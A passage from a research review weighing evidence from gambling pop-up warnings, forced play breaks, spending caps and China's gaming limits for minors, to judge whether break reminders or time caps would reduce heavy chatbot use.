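The meta-analysis found no significant difference between laboratory and real settings, but it had only four behavioural results from real settings. The two largest came from the studies of the 1,000-game message, which counted sessions that ended when the message appeared. The Danish experiments measured the total players staked over several weeks. A message that ends one long session in a hundred can increase the number of stopped sessions ninefold but barely change the total staked.

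Participants in a laboratory also have few of the usual reasons to ignore a message. McGivern's students had no money of their own at stake, and they could probably guess how the experimenters hoped they would bet. The researchers had also screened out anyone with a serious gambling problem, as ethics rules usually require. On a real site, the message competes with a product built to hold attention, and regular customers have often seen it before. The Danish authority couldn't check whether players had noticed its messages, so inattention may explain part of the result.

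Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, tried to combine the two settings by inviting French online gamblers to a hospital laboratory to play on their favourite website with their own money. They interrupted play with four pop-ups, which showed some participants information about risks and odds, others self-appraisal questions, and a control group blank boxes. Among the 58 people in the analysis, neither kind of message had a clear effect on the money or time spent during the session. Of those who saw a message with text, 83% said it had little or no impact on their play, and more than half found the interruptions disturbing. Both figures were higher among gamblers at risk of a problem. Several participants compared the boxes to pop-up advertisements.

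The control group also had to close a box, so this trial tested the effect of the text, not the interruption. Whether a pause helps by itself is a question for research on forced breaks.

Timing within the session may matter too. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed nine studies of generic pop-ups and called the evidence "mixed and inconclusive". In one, warnings reduced the number of spins among people who were winning but not among those who were losing. In another, self-appraisal messages slowed betting during a losing streak, but players then staked more per bet. A reminder that changes one measure of use can therefore leave total use unchanged or even increase it.

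The most successful message in that review told players that after a set period they could no longer win the jackpot, and they slowed down considerably. But this message announced a real change in what the game offered, whereas most warnings leave the game just as attractive.

Recent trials have not restored support for the laboratory result. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 4,532 British gamblers to a simulated website with no message or with one of three messages at the top of the page. A message designed to make safety tools seem normal raised the average stated likelihood of taking some protective step, such as setting a deposit limit, from 21.1% to as much as 24.5%. The rise was mostly among people with no sign of a gambling problem, and no message made a significant difference among those at some risk. Adding a self-appraisal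 question led more people to click through to the safety tools but did not raise intentions any further, which counts against Gaudett's more hopeful reading.

The same trial measured both whether people started playing and how much they staked. About 8% of people who saw no message closed the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. Among people who did choose a game, the messages had no significant effect on the stake. Participants had come to answer a survey and were betting imaginary money, so declining to play was easy. Still, a message plausibly works better on someone who hasn't started than on someone already absorbed. One participant complained that the message looked "like a cookie bar", and Ambrose expected people to treat chatbot reminders like cookie bars too.

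Researchers are still trying to make laboratory studies more realistic. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*, a trial protocol, describes a replica bar in which 80 participants will wrongly believe they are risking their own money. That should make their choices more natural, but it won't show how people respond to a message they have already seen many times.

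### Correcting false beliefs about chance

Messages about odds are the closest gambling research comes to the problem of belief entrenchment. They usually target the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely) and the illusion of control over random draws. These beliefs help keep people playing, so correcting them ought to reduce gambling.

The largest recent test was an experiment by Norway's state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, with 18,981 new online casino customers. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. On their third day of play, most customers received either a 49-second video or a three-question quiz, and a control group received neither. One quiz question was whether several losses in a row make a win more likely next time. The video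 or quiz was optional for some customers, while others had to complete it before they could play, or before they could open another game.

Only 7.1% of customers who were offered the video as an option finished it, compared with more than 98% of those who had to watch it before playing. But customers who received a lesson gambled as much afterwards as the control group, and were no more likely to take breaks, exclude themselves or change their loss limits. Norway already imposes spending limits on everyone, which may have left less room for improvement. The trial didn't measure beliefs, so it's unclear whether the lesson failed to convince people or convinced them without changing what they did.

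There is evidence that people can accept a correction and keep playing. Arshad and colleagues cite research in which information centres in casinos corrected misunderstandings about randomness but did not change gambling. In the French trial, at-risk gamblers who had seen the informative messages scored lower on illusion of control 15 days later, while the control group's score rose. The amount they wagered did not fall correspondingly. This finding is tentative because the groups were tiny and the researchers tested many outcomes.

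Other studies are more encouraging. A field study tested a banner explaining that video lottery results are random, and reported fewer false beliefs among problem gamblers and less gambling overall. *Gambling-Related Distortions and Problem Gambling in Adolescents* describes a training programme in probability and superstitious thinking that reduced false beliefs for at least six months, with some change in gambling as well. However, a course that lets teenagers practise reasoning about chance gives them far more help than a message box that someone closes after eight seconds.

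For gambling regulators, a correction that changes players' beliefs but not their play has failed, because the harm is the money and time lost. For someone like Brooks, the belief was a large part of the harm, so a correction that changed it would be a partial success even if he kept chatting as much. In that respect, the gambling evidence is more hopeful for chatbots than it looks from the turnover figures.

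But the comparison only supports messages that correct a false belief, and "time for a break?" doesn't correct one. A gambling operator can write one sentence about randomness that is true for every customer, but a chatbot company can't write a standard sentence that refutes every user's private theory.

### What to expect from a break reminder

If chatbot users respond as online slot players did, a dismissible reminder will end about one long session in a hundred when it appears, and will make no measurable difference to total use. Suppose someone chats for as long as Brooks did and sees four reminders a day. If each has a separate 1.4% chance of ending the session, the reminders will end a session on about one day in 18, or roughly one day in Brooks's three weeks. This is probably an overestimate, because someone who has dismissed three reminders is unlikely to be as willing to stop at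 the fourth.

Chatbot users may respond differently from gamblers. Someone using a chatbot for work has no losses to win back and may welcome a prompt to stand up. But the reminder is meant to protect vulnerable users, and one who believes that the world's payment systems depend on the next reply has at least as strong a reason to press "Keep chatting" as a gambler has to press "OK".

Better design could make reminders somewhat more effective. The gambling studies suggest that messages about the user's own behaviour work better, so "You have been chatting for six hours" would probably work better than "a while". A notice when the user opens the app might also do more than one in the middle of a conversation. Yet even when the response rate doubled from 0.67%, more than 98% of sessions continued. The gambling evidence suggests that Premise 2, which requires a limit to reduce total use, is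 false for reminders that users can dismiss.

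## Do forced breaks reduce gambling?

A forced break keeps gamblers away while it lasts and, in the best experiment so far, for a few minutes afterward. Nobody has shown that forced breaks reduce how much people gamble over a month or the harm they suffer.

There is little research on forced breaks in gambling. Riley and colleagues found only four studies, which they considered as inconclusive as the studies of pop-ups. One of the four examines a break that British players face after repeated deposits, not after a set time. The four do not include the largest and best-designed study, a randomised experiment at Norway's Norsk Tipping.

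### The Norsk Tipping experiment

Before the experiment, Norsk Tipping already stopped its online customers from betting for 90 seconds after about an hour of continuous play. A pop-up showed how long they had been playing and a countdown to when they could bet again. Between April 17 and May 21, 2020, the company varied this break at random. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) analysed 156,989 breaks among 21,129 players in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. Norsk Tipping's customers all gamble through personal accounts, so they couldn't avoid the break by opening a second session on another device.

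About 60% of the players kept the existing break as a control group, because longer breaks might have had unforeseen effects. The rest were split into seven groups. Six had a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, either with or without personal feedback showing how much the player had bet, won and lost that day. The seventh had a 90-second break with feedback but no countdown, so players didn't know when it would end. Unlike the control group, all seven also had a logout button on the pop-up.

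The main measure was the time to next session, which runs from the end of the forced break to the player's next bet. The researchers also compared how much each player bet in the hour before the break and in the first hour after returning. In the table, total time away is the forced break plus the median time to next session.

| Break | Median time to next session | Slowest quarter stayed away at least | Median total time away | Median change in amount bet |
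|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button (control) | 0.5 min | 2.2 min | 2.0 min | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 min | 3.0 min | 2.1 min | −19.2% |
| 90 seconds, feedback | 0.6 min | 2.6 min | 2.1 min | −20.0% |
| 90 seconds, feedback, no countdown | 1.0 min | 4.0 min | 2.5 min | −22.6% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 min | 9.1 min | 6.6 min | −19.1% |
| 5 minutes, feedback | 1.6 min | 8.7 min | 6.6 min | −19.6% |
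| 15 minutes | 6.5 min | 39.9 min | 21.5 min | −17.3% |
| 15 minutes, feedback | 6.7 min | 45.5 min | 21.7 min | −19.6% |

After half of the breaks in the control group, players were betting again within 30 seconds of being allowed to. Players chose to stay away longer after longer breaks. The voluntary pause after a 15-minute break was four times as long as after a 5-minute break, though the break itself was only three times as long. After a quarter of the 15-minute breaks, players stayed away for at least another 40 minutes. Across all groups, players stayed away for more than 24 hours after only 1,398 breaks, or 0.9%.

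### Large percentages of a few seconds

Hopfgartner and colleagues also report these results as percentages, which sound far more impressive. Compared with a 90-second break, a 5-minute break lengthened the time to the next session by 182% and a 15-minute break by 809%. The percentages are large because the starting times are short. In their statistical model, a typical player in the control group returned after about 38 seconds. The logout button lengthened that by 24%, to about 48 seconds, and adding 809% to 48 seconds gives a little over seven minutes.

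The model counts every break separately, so people who gambled a lot affect the result much more than people who gambled a little. A quarter of the players had only one break in the five weeks, while one player had 306, or almost nine a day. The results therefore describe the typical break rather than the typical customer, which may be reasonable for a measure meant to protect heavy gamblers.

The length of the break made no clear difference to how much players bet when they came back. All the groups bet about a fifth less in the hour after a break than in the hour before. *Research review*, a summary written for the International Association of Gaming Regulators, takes this as a sign that breaks of all three lengths may help people to reduce excessive betting. Hopfgartner and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects regression to the mean, because breaks interrupt unusually intense sessions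 and the next session is likely to be more ordinary. Also, players by definition gambled throughout the hour before a break, but they might have stopped ten minutes into the hour after it. Since every group had a break, the experiment can't show whether breaks contributed to the fall.

Personal feedback did not lengthen the time before players' next session, whatever the length of the break. The researchers had expected players to respond to their own figures, but the result fits the disappointing results for pop-ups in the Danish field experiments. Hiding the countdown had more effect, and players paused about 66% longer than after the ordinary 90-second break. However, some of those players may not have noticed that they could bet again, and they would probably have learned the length of the break eventually.

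The logout button, which OpenAI's break reminder lacks, is the easiest of these changes to make. Its effect amounts to seconds, but it was measured in a randomised comparison. Easier exits may matter more when they lead to something longer than a pause. Lotteritilsynet, Norway's gambling regulator, notes in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) that Norsk Tipping made its pause and self-exclusion functions easier to see in November 2025. Self-exclusions from its online casino then rose by 350%, and few people reversed them. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but the increase is hard to dismiss.

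### Who responded, and what lasted

The same team, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, returned to the experiment in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (2023), using records from before and after it. They studied 12,510 players who had at least one break before the experiment and one during it, and split them in half by how quickly they had usually returned after a break before the experiment. The faster half, whom they call hurried, had a median time to next session of 0.17 minutes, or ten seconds, compared with 1.4 minutes for the other half. Hurried players also tended to stake more per bet and trigger more breaks, although they bet less in total in the hour before a break.

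A 15-minute break lengthened the time until the next session by 1,863% for hurried players and by 966% for the others. The researchers had expected hurried players to be the hardest to slow down, because they would be the most eager to return. They compared each group's change during the experiment with the control group's change over the same weeks, which removes seasonal effects.

Hurried players' time away increased the most in percentage terms but probably the least in minutes. Adding 1,863% to ten seconds gives a little over three minutes, while adding 966% to 1.4 minutes gives about fifteen. These figures are rough because they apply the model's percentages to each group's earlier median, but the researchers confirm that hurried players still returned sooner after breaks of every length.

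Longer breaks also led more players to stop for the day, which the researchers defined as not betting again until the next date and for at least seven hours. More players logged out as the breaks got longer. Those who used the logout button generally stayed away longest, and those who sat through the countdown returned soonest. That difference mostly reflects who chose to log out, since players who already wanted to stop were more likely to use the button.

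When Norsk Tipping restored the 90-second break for everyone, most of the effect disappeared. But among players who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks, the time to next session remained 66% longer than before for hurried players and 60% longer for the others. If they had started near the median for their half, that is about seven extra seconds for hurried players and 50 for the others. The number of breaks was also not random, because it depended on how much each person played.

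About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet after the experiment. Hopfgartner and colleagues see this as good news, because customers who resented the longer break could have moved to a site with weaker protection. But one bet is a very low threshold for counting a player as active. Players who had cut their gambling by half would meet it, as would players who had spent every break on a rival site.

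### Evidence that breaks backfire

Two earlier studies suggested that forced breaks could do harm. In the first, *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015), 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes and were then randomly assigned to no break, a 3-minute break or an 8-minute break. Students reported more craving to continue after a break than without one, and more after the longer break than after the shorter one. The breaks did not reduce dissociation, which they are supposed to interrupt. According to Harris and Griffiths, unpleasant arousal during the break accounted for its effect on craving. This closely matches what McConaghy's behaviour completion model predicts.

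However, the students played for only 15 minutes and without real money, which is unlikely to put anyone in a trance. An eight-minute break may also be long enough to frustrate people but too short for the frustration to pass. The study measured what students said they felt, not whether they went on to gamble more. These criticisms are reasonable, though some come from Auer and Griffiths, whose own experiment gave a more favourable result.

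In the Norwegian data, however, players didn't return faster or bet more after longer breaks, as they should have if the breaks had built up a stronger craving. Nobody asked the players about craving, so the data can't rule it out, but they suggest that any craving was too weak to change how a typical player behaved after a 15-minute break.

In the second study, *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (2019), Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths looked at 7,190 people who used Norsk Tipping's video lottery terminals, which resemble slot machines, in early 2018. The terminals forced a 90-second break after an hour. The researchers matched sessions that ended in a forced break with similar sessions that did not. They found no significant difference in the stake or length of the next session, but players who had been forced to stop spent more over the following 24 hours.

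The comparison has a serious selection problem. Everyone who reached an hour got the break, so the matched sessions had to come from people who stopped shortly before. Someone still playing at 60 minutes will probably gamble more that day than someone who chose to stop at 58, with or without a break. Auer and colleagues give this explanation themselves. In later papers, the same team nevertheless describes the study as having found higher stakes and longer sessions after a break, which contradicts the study's own abstract. Whichever description is right, the study gives no reliable evidence that breaks increase gambling or that a 90-second break is enough to reduce it.

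### A three-minute break during a losing streak

Breaks could also help by making people play more carefully when they resume. *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* (Parke, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 74 experienced gamblers and a card game on a tablet. Each player received £40 in credit, bet 50p at a time, and could keep whatever was left. The researchers fixed the results in advance so that players won occasionally during the first 91 bets, had £30 left after 100, and would lose every bet from then on until the money ran out.

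After the hundredth bet, one group kept betting without a break. A second group saw the word "Freeze" on the screen for three minutes. A third spent three minutes playing a reaction game meant to prime self-control, in which they had to press a red die quickly but hold back whenever a bell rang. From then on, everyone could cash out.

Both kinds of break slowed players down during the losing streak, the reaction game more than the frozen screen, but neither significantly reduced the number of losing bets. Players made an average of 21.67 further bets with no break, 17.34 after the frozen screen and 21.54 after the reaction game (p = 0.67). With about 25 people in each group, the frozen screen's 20% reduction could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

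The slowing is of limited use because players bet so quickly to begin with. Before the break, they waited an average of 0.23 seconds between seeing a result and betting again, and only 0.21 seconds after a loss. Even doubling that pause would leave them less than half a second to think about whether to stop. Most players in all three groups cashed out before losing half their money, perhaps because the researchers had excluded anyone with a gambling problem. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, another laboratory study of gamblers without a gambling problem, found that brief pauses did not improve their ability to hold back an automatic response.

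### Industry ties and missing measures

Nearly all the evidence from real gamblers comes from one operator and one group of researchers. Norsk Tipping supplied the data, and the regulator, Lotteritilsynet, called the experiment the company's own research project in its *Rapport til Norsk Tippings generalforsamling 2020* (2020). Michael Auer, who worked on all three Norwegian studies, was affiliated with Neccton, which sells player-monitoring software to gambling operators. Mark Griffiths, who also worked on all three, had recommended in 2012 that online operators impose a break of at least five minutes after an hour's play. The researchers describe the data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the analysis. Parke's study had university funding, but Parke had recently received grants from GambleAware, a British charity that relied on donations from gambling companies.

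These ties don't make the main result implausible. Longer breaks presumably cost an operator money, so Norsk Tipping had no obvious motive to exaggerate their effect. The ties are more of a concern in how the researchers present the results. They write in the 2023 paper that "even short mandatory breaks improve matters", but the experiment had no group without breaks, so it could not have shown this. But they also warn that an operator could use findings like theirs to deliberately choose a weak tool and take credit for it.

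Nobody measured harm, which is a larger gap. Neither analysis of the experiment reports how much players in each group lost over the five weeks or how many hours they played in total, although the company records every bet. Neither has data on debt, distress or symptoms of a gambling problem. The researchers knew only each player's age, gender and betting history, so they had to use a quick return to gambling as a rough sign of a possible problem.

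### Norway's 15-minute rule

In December 2020, Norsk Tipping lengthened the forced break in its online casino and similar games to 15 minutes, at first as a temporary measure. It also lowered the monthly and daily loss limits, stopped direct marketing to customers aged 18 to 25 and launched fewer new casino games than planned, according to the company's announcement, *Ekstra ansvarlighetstiltak forlenges* (Sletten, 2021). The company's head of responsible gambling said that the pandemic and an unusual December made the effects hard to isolate. Norway's gambling regulation now requires a break of at least 15 minutes after an hour of online casino play and 5 minutes after an hour on a terminal (*Engelsk oversettelse av ny pengespillforskrift*).

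We can learn little about the break from what has happened since. The casino had about 400,000 players in 2025, twice as many as five or six years earlier. Their average monthly losses have been falling, which Lotteritilsynet attributes to lower limits for young players, messages to customers and other measures. In the category that includes casino games, the company rated 6.7% of players as high-risk, up from 6.5% the year before. The regulator doubts that the measures as a whole are strong enough.

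Even a mandatory break depends on software that can tell when someone is playing. In August 2025 a Norsk Tipping customer played for nearly two hours without being stopped. The customer reached the one-hour limit during a 43-minute bonus round, but the system did not register the bets in that round as play, so it treated the customer as having already taken a break of more than 15 minutes. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026) ordered the company to fix the problem by November 15, 2026 or pay 15,000 kroner a day. The company had objected that the law doesn't define "an hour's play" and compared the case to its digital Advent calendar. The regulator replied that hardly anyone thinks they are gambling continuously from December 1 to 24 just because they have doors left to open.

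The same problem would be harder for chatbot companies. A user may spend twenty minutes reading a long answer, or waiting while the chatbot works on a task, without sending a message. A timer that counts only messages could record that as a break, even though the user was still absorbed in the conversation.

### Less time, but the same beliefs?

Premise 2 requires a reduction in total use, and forced breaks come closer to achieving that than reminders do. A player can't gamble on the site during the break, and after longer breaks players stay away somewhat longer than they have to. Suppose a chatbot imposed a 15-minute break after every hour, and someone who chatted for fourteen hours a day, as Brooks did, responded like the median Norwegian gambler. If he stopped at his usual time each night, he would lose about three and a half hours of conversation and still have more than ten. Most of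 the lost time would come from the forced breaks, and only about an hour from staying away longer by choice.

But this assumes that he would not make up the time later or on another company's chatbot, and the Norwegian researchers did not measure either. The experiment also lasted only five weeks. Over a longer period, players might get used to a 15-minute break and return faster, as most already did after the 90-second one, or they might form a habit of doing something else. Norsk Tipping has had data on this since 2020, but nobody appears to have published an analysis. The evidence so far supports Premise 2 within a session on one service, but does not show whether breaks reduce total use.

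The Norsk Tipping experiment couldn't test Premise 3, that an interruption weakens the belief, because nobody asked players what they believed before or after the breaks. Their behaviour is only indirect evidence, and it gives the premise little support. Players who returned after a 15-minute break bet about as much as those who had waited 90 seconds, though they should have bet less if the longer break had given them a more sober view of their gambling. The players who reconsidered may have been the ones who stayed away, but most of the change in behaviour ended when the long breaks did.

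Harris and Griffiths describe a small experiment in which Cloutier and colleagues compared pauses with messages that corrected false beliefs. The 40 students, chosen for their strong illusion of control over chance, played video lottery terminals in a simulated bar. The messages reduced the false beliefs significantly more than the pauses did, but neither had a clear effect on gambling. These students apparently needed to be told what was wrong with their reasoning, even if a pause gave them time to think.

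A much longer interruption may work differently. Riley and colleagues describe a randomised trial, also by Caillon's team, in which at-risk online gamblers excluded themselves from gambling sites for seven days. Their cravings and distorted beliefs about gambling decreased, but their gambling habits did not change in the short term. The unchanged habits are disappointing for gambling regulators, but for someone in a delusional spiral, weakening the false belief would be the main benefit. Brooks could have spent a 15-minute break writing to the National Security Agency, but a week also gives a person time to sleep and talk to other people.

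## Time and spending caps: who uses them and how people get round them

Few people choose to cap their own use. Caps that apply to everyone can reduce use substantially, but some heavy users get round them by borrowing an account or moving to another service.

A cap can keep someone away for the rest of the day or month, much longer than Norway's 15-minute break. Gambling caps usually limit how much money a player may deposit, bet or lose, rather than how long they may play. These money caps are good evidence of whether people choose limits and how they evade them, but weaker evidence of how much a cap would reduce the time people spend, because a gambler can stretch a fixed budget by placing smaller bets.

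### Limits that people can choose

Since May 2019, Australian betting companies have had to let every online customer set a binding deposit limit and prompt customers regularly about it, as Hing, Browne and colleagues (2021) explain in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment*. Prompts persuade few people to set a limit. Riley and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers sent messages to around 25,000 customers of Australian betting sites. Of the recipients, 0.71% set a deposit limit, about nine times the 0.08% in a control group. In another study, of almost 50,000 gamblers, 1.31% chose a limit.

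Uptake is low partly because gamblers think these tools are for people who are already in trouble. An optional cap on a chatbot would have the same problem. Brooks believed he had made a major discovery, so he had little reason to think he needed a time limit.

There is much less evidence on time limits than on money limits. *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) mentions only one known study of voluntary time limits that used real gambling records. It covered customers of the Austrian site win2day, and time limits mattered less than money limits for every type of player except poker players. In a laboratory study with 43 participants, people played for less time in a virtual casino if they were explicitly asked to consider a time limit.

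### The selection problem

In the Australian trial and the study of 50,000 gamblers, people who set a limit then cut their gambling more than people who did not. The limit itself may not explain the difference, because many people who set one have just lost more than they intended or have already decided to cut down.

Suppose some gamblers who each lost £500 last month decide to be more careful, and each would lose £300 next month with or without a limit. They all set limits, while less worried gamblers keep losing £500 each. If we compared the two groups, the limits would appear to have saved each gambler £200, even though they had no effect.

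A fairer test compares everyone who received a prompt with everyone who did not, whether or not they set a limit. Ivanova and colleagues made this comparison among online gamblers. Those who received prompts were more likely to set limits, but they didn't gamble any less than the control group. The review by Riley and colleagues contrasts this with the Australian result, but the two are compatible, because people who set limits can gamble less than others even if the limits have no effect.

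If prompts persuade only an extra 0.6% of customers to set a limit, average gambling will hardly change, even if the limits work perfectly for those few. Ivanova's fairer test therefore shows that prompting people to set limits does little for customers as a whole, but not whether a limit helps the person who sets it.

### Victoria's YourPlay scheme

On December 1, 2015, the Australian state of Victoria launched YourPlay, a card that lets people track their spending and set limits on money or time at any gaming machine in the state. The government's announcement, *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide* (Premier of Victoria, 2015), cited a study that found one in three players would use such a system.

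Hardly anyone used YourPlay, Victoria's voluntary scheme for setting time and spending limits on gaming machines. In *Evaluation of YourPlay*, Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019) calculated that sessions with a card accounted for 0.01% of the money staked on machines in the state's hotels and clubs in 2017–18. Voluntary schemes elsewhere had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%. One venue manager told the evaluators that the scheme had not been a success, although it had been implemented successfully.

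The YourPlay technology was reliable, and all 502 venues had installed it and trained their staff before the launch, but working cards were hard to get. Researchers posing as customers made 157 visits and got a working card with the limit they had asked for in only 24. In 14 more, the card worked but had the wrong limit or none. In the other 119, staff issued no card, only a loyalty card, or a card that didn't work. Staff discouraged the researcher from joining in ten visits. The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone who joined a loyalty scheme, but they did so in only 31% of visits.

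The uptake figure therefore partly reflects how hard the venues made it to join. A venue earns less when its customers stop early, and a chatbot company that depends on frequent use has a similar conflict of interest. Users can turn on an app setting without going through staff, but a company can still make the setting hard to find.

Between 24% and 29% of cardholders said YourPlay made it easier to keep to their limits. They had sought out a card and managed to get one, so the selection problem applies to them too. Whetton and colleagues estimated that the scheme cost 57.1 million Australian dollars in total over five years, and that reducing harm cost about 1,163 dollars for each gambler who benefited at all.

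YourPlay also let people carry on after they reached their limit, as many voluntary systems do. McMahon, Thomson and colleagues, in *Effects of prevention and harm reduction interventions on gambling behaviours*, combined ten earlier reviews and concluded that voluntary tools work only as far as people keep to them. Of 13 studies of limits, seven found no change in gambling and six found shorter play or less gambling. In one study 80% of users exceeded their limits, and in another 30.2% did. People with a gambling problem were more likely both to set high limits and to exceed them. All ten reviews had significant methodological weaknesses, so the seven-to-six split is weak evidence of whether limits work, but it is hard to dispute that many people don't keep to them.

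### Limits that players must set

An operator can solve the uptake problem by making limits mandatory, but the limits also have to be low enough to matter. In 2005 the betting company bwin required every customer to choose a deposit limit, with a maximum of €1,000 a day or €5,000 a month. Only 0.3% of 47,000 sports bettors tried to exceed their limits over two years, but 95% never deposited more than €1,050 in a month, well below the monthly maximum. A chatbot company could report equally good compliance with a cap of 16 hours a day because few users would reach it.

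Norway's system is stricter. Norsk Tipping identifies customers by a player card for everything except scratchcards bought in shops. In 2016 it introduced a maximum loss of 20,000 kroner a month, then about €2,100, across all its games. Anyone playing its riskier games online also had to choose a personal monthly limit. Online casino games had separate maximums of 4,000 kroner a day and 10,000 a month.

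Auer and colleagues examined the records of players who received a message after losing 80% of their personal limit. The table compares the 10% of these players who lost the least in the first three months of 2017 with the 10% who lost the most.

| | Lowest losses | Highest losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over three months | 504 kroner | 9,660 kroner |
| Average personal monthly limit | 323 kroner | 4,030 kroner |
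| Chose the 20,000-kroner maximum | 0% | 2% |
| Raised their limit at least once | 15% | 38% |
| Rated as high-risk by the company's software | 0% | 23% |

Very few people sidestepped the requirement by choosing the maximum. Heavy gamblers were much more likely to raise their limit. An increase took effect only on the first day of the next month, while a reduction took effect at once. A chatbot company could sensibly copy this rule, since it would stop someone from lifting a daily cap at two in the morning.

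Auer and colleagues also report that the reminder significantly reduced gambling relative to similar players who did not receive it. Expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the house's average share) rose in both groups between early 2017 and that summer, by about 10% among players who received the reminder and about 55% among those who did not.

Selection may account for much of that gap. The two groups had gambled similar amounts, but only one had come close to its limits, so its members had probably chosen lower ones. Those lower limits, or the caution behind them, could have reduced their gambling even without the reminder. Among the 10% of gamblers with the highest losses, the reminder made no clear difference. The study also had to leave out 40% of those who received the reminder, mostly heavy gamblers, because nobody in the control group resembled them closely enough.

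Measuring the effect of the 20,000-kroner cap itself would require comparing capped players with players who had no cap, and knowing how much people lost elsewhere.

### What one operator's records leave out

Some ways of getting round a cap are easier to measure than others. An operator can see from its records when a limit is too high to affect anyone, as happened at bwin. If a man plays on his wife's card, the operator records his bets as hers, so he appears to have stopped gambling. If he moves to another operator, the first operator has no record of his later bets.

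Suppose a gambler reaches his 10,000-kroner casino maximum at Norsk Tipping on the twentieth of the month, then loses another 5,000 on a foreign website. Norsk Tipping's records would show only that he stopped at his limit. *How Norsk Tipping prevents problem gambling among online casino players* (Hoffmann, 2023), written by an adviser at the company, puts its share of Norway's online casino market at approximately 60%. All the Norwegian studies, including the experiment with longer breaks, leave out the other 40% or so.

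Some direct evidence shows that people restricted in one place gamble elsewhere. Riley and colleagues cite a study in which many people excluded from casinos visited casinos in neighbouring jurisdictions. Australia's deposit limits make this easy because they apply to each company separately, so a customer with accounts at five companies has five limits. The think tank Grattan Institute's *A better bet* (2024) called for a national system for online gambling with mandatory maximum losses, and for the federal government to investigate a universal system. Another approach is to set the limit at the payment service, so that it covers every gambling site the person pays through that service.

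### China's limits on video games

The closest test of a legal cap on hours comes from China. In November 2019 the government limited online gaming by under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned it overnight. Since September 2021, it has allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect of the first rule. They used records of seven billion hours of play in China, covering the 11 weeks before the rule took effect and the 11 weeks after. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playing time. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of the week.

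Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% of player profiles in an average week to 0.88%. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before, well below the twofold change that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Several other countries had larger increases over the same weeks, so there was no sign that the rule had increased heavy play. The researchers also found no fall when they followed 10,000 individual players, or when they checked the weeks around the stricter 2021 rule.

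But the records didn't include players' ages, and the rule applied only to minors. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If their share of heavy play in Unity's records was similar, stopping all of them would have lowered the figure from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Ordinary weekly variation could hide a change that small, and heavy play could not have halved. Minors' share may have been larger before the rule, but it would have had to be many times larger for this test to detect even perfect compliance.

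Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data can't establish this. The games in the sample also came mostly from small developers. If only large companies enforced the rule, children may have moved to small companies' games, increasing play in these records while their total play fell. The records also contain almost 2.5 billion player profiles, more than China's population, so one child with several profiles could look like several light players.

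Later research that had data on age found a clear reduction. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare minors with young adults before and after the 2021 rule. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic. In an earlier draft, Wang estimated that the rule cut the time high school students under 18 spent online by 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259 before the rule. The share who played any games fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 58%, and the share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 points from 24%. The rule allowed no online play from Monday to Thursday, except on holidays, so those who still played daily must have been breaking it or playing offline games, which it didn't cover.

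The estimate of 56 minutes is probably too high. By Wang's own calculation, a typical student who obeyed the rule completely would have lost about 48 minutes of gaming a day, and many students didn't obey it or watched videos instead. But even half the estimated effect would be far larger than any effect gambling messages have had. The extra time did not detectably improve grades, and there were tentative signs of worse mental well-being.

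### How Chinese teenagers got round the limit

Chinese games companies must check each player's real name against a national database, so a child who wants more time usually needs an adult's identity. Three months after the 2021 rule began, Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 430 heavy gamers aged 9 to 18 (*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, 2024). Of these, 14% said they used a family member's identity, and 3% said they rented an account. In other surveys that Wang cites, about a third of minors used their parents' accounts.

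The 14% is probably an underestimate. Everyone in the sample had played at least two hours a day when the legal maximum on an ordinary day was 90 minutes, so most had presumably found a way round the earlier rule. Children may also be reluctant to admit getting round the limits in a questionnaire sent through their teachers.

A larger survey by the same team shows the problem with self-reports. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that 93.6% of 2,715 young people said they complied with the law, and that average play had fallen from 60 minutes a day to 44. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the legal limit was three in an ordinary week. Offline games may explain some of the difference.

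*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports less play among 459 rural adolescents over the year after the 2021 rule. The study had no comparison group, and its first survey took place in the month the rule came into force. Of the adolescents who showed signs of smartphone addiction, 45% had no smartphone of their own. Some probably played on a relative's phone, where the game might already be logged in to an adult's account.

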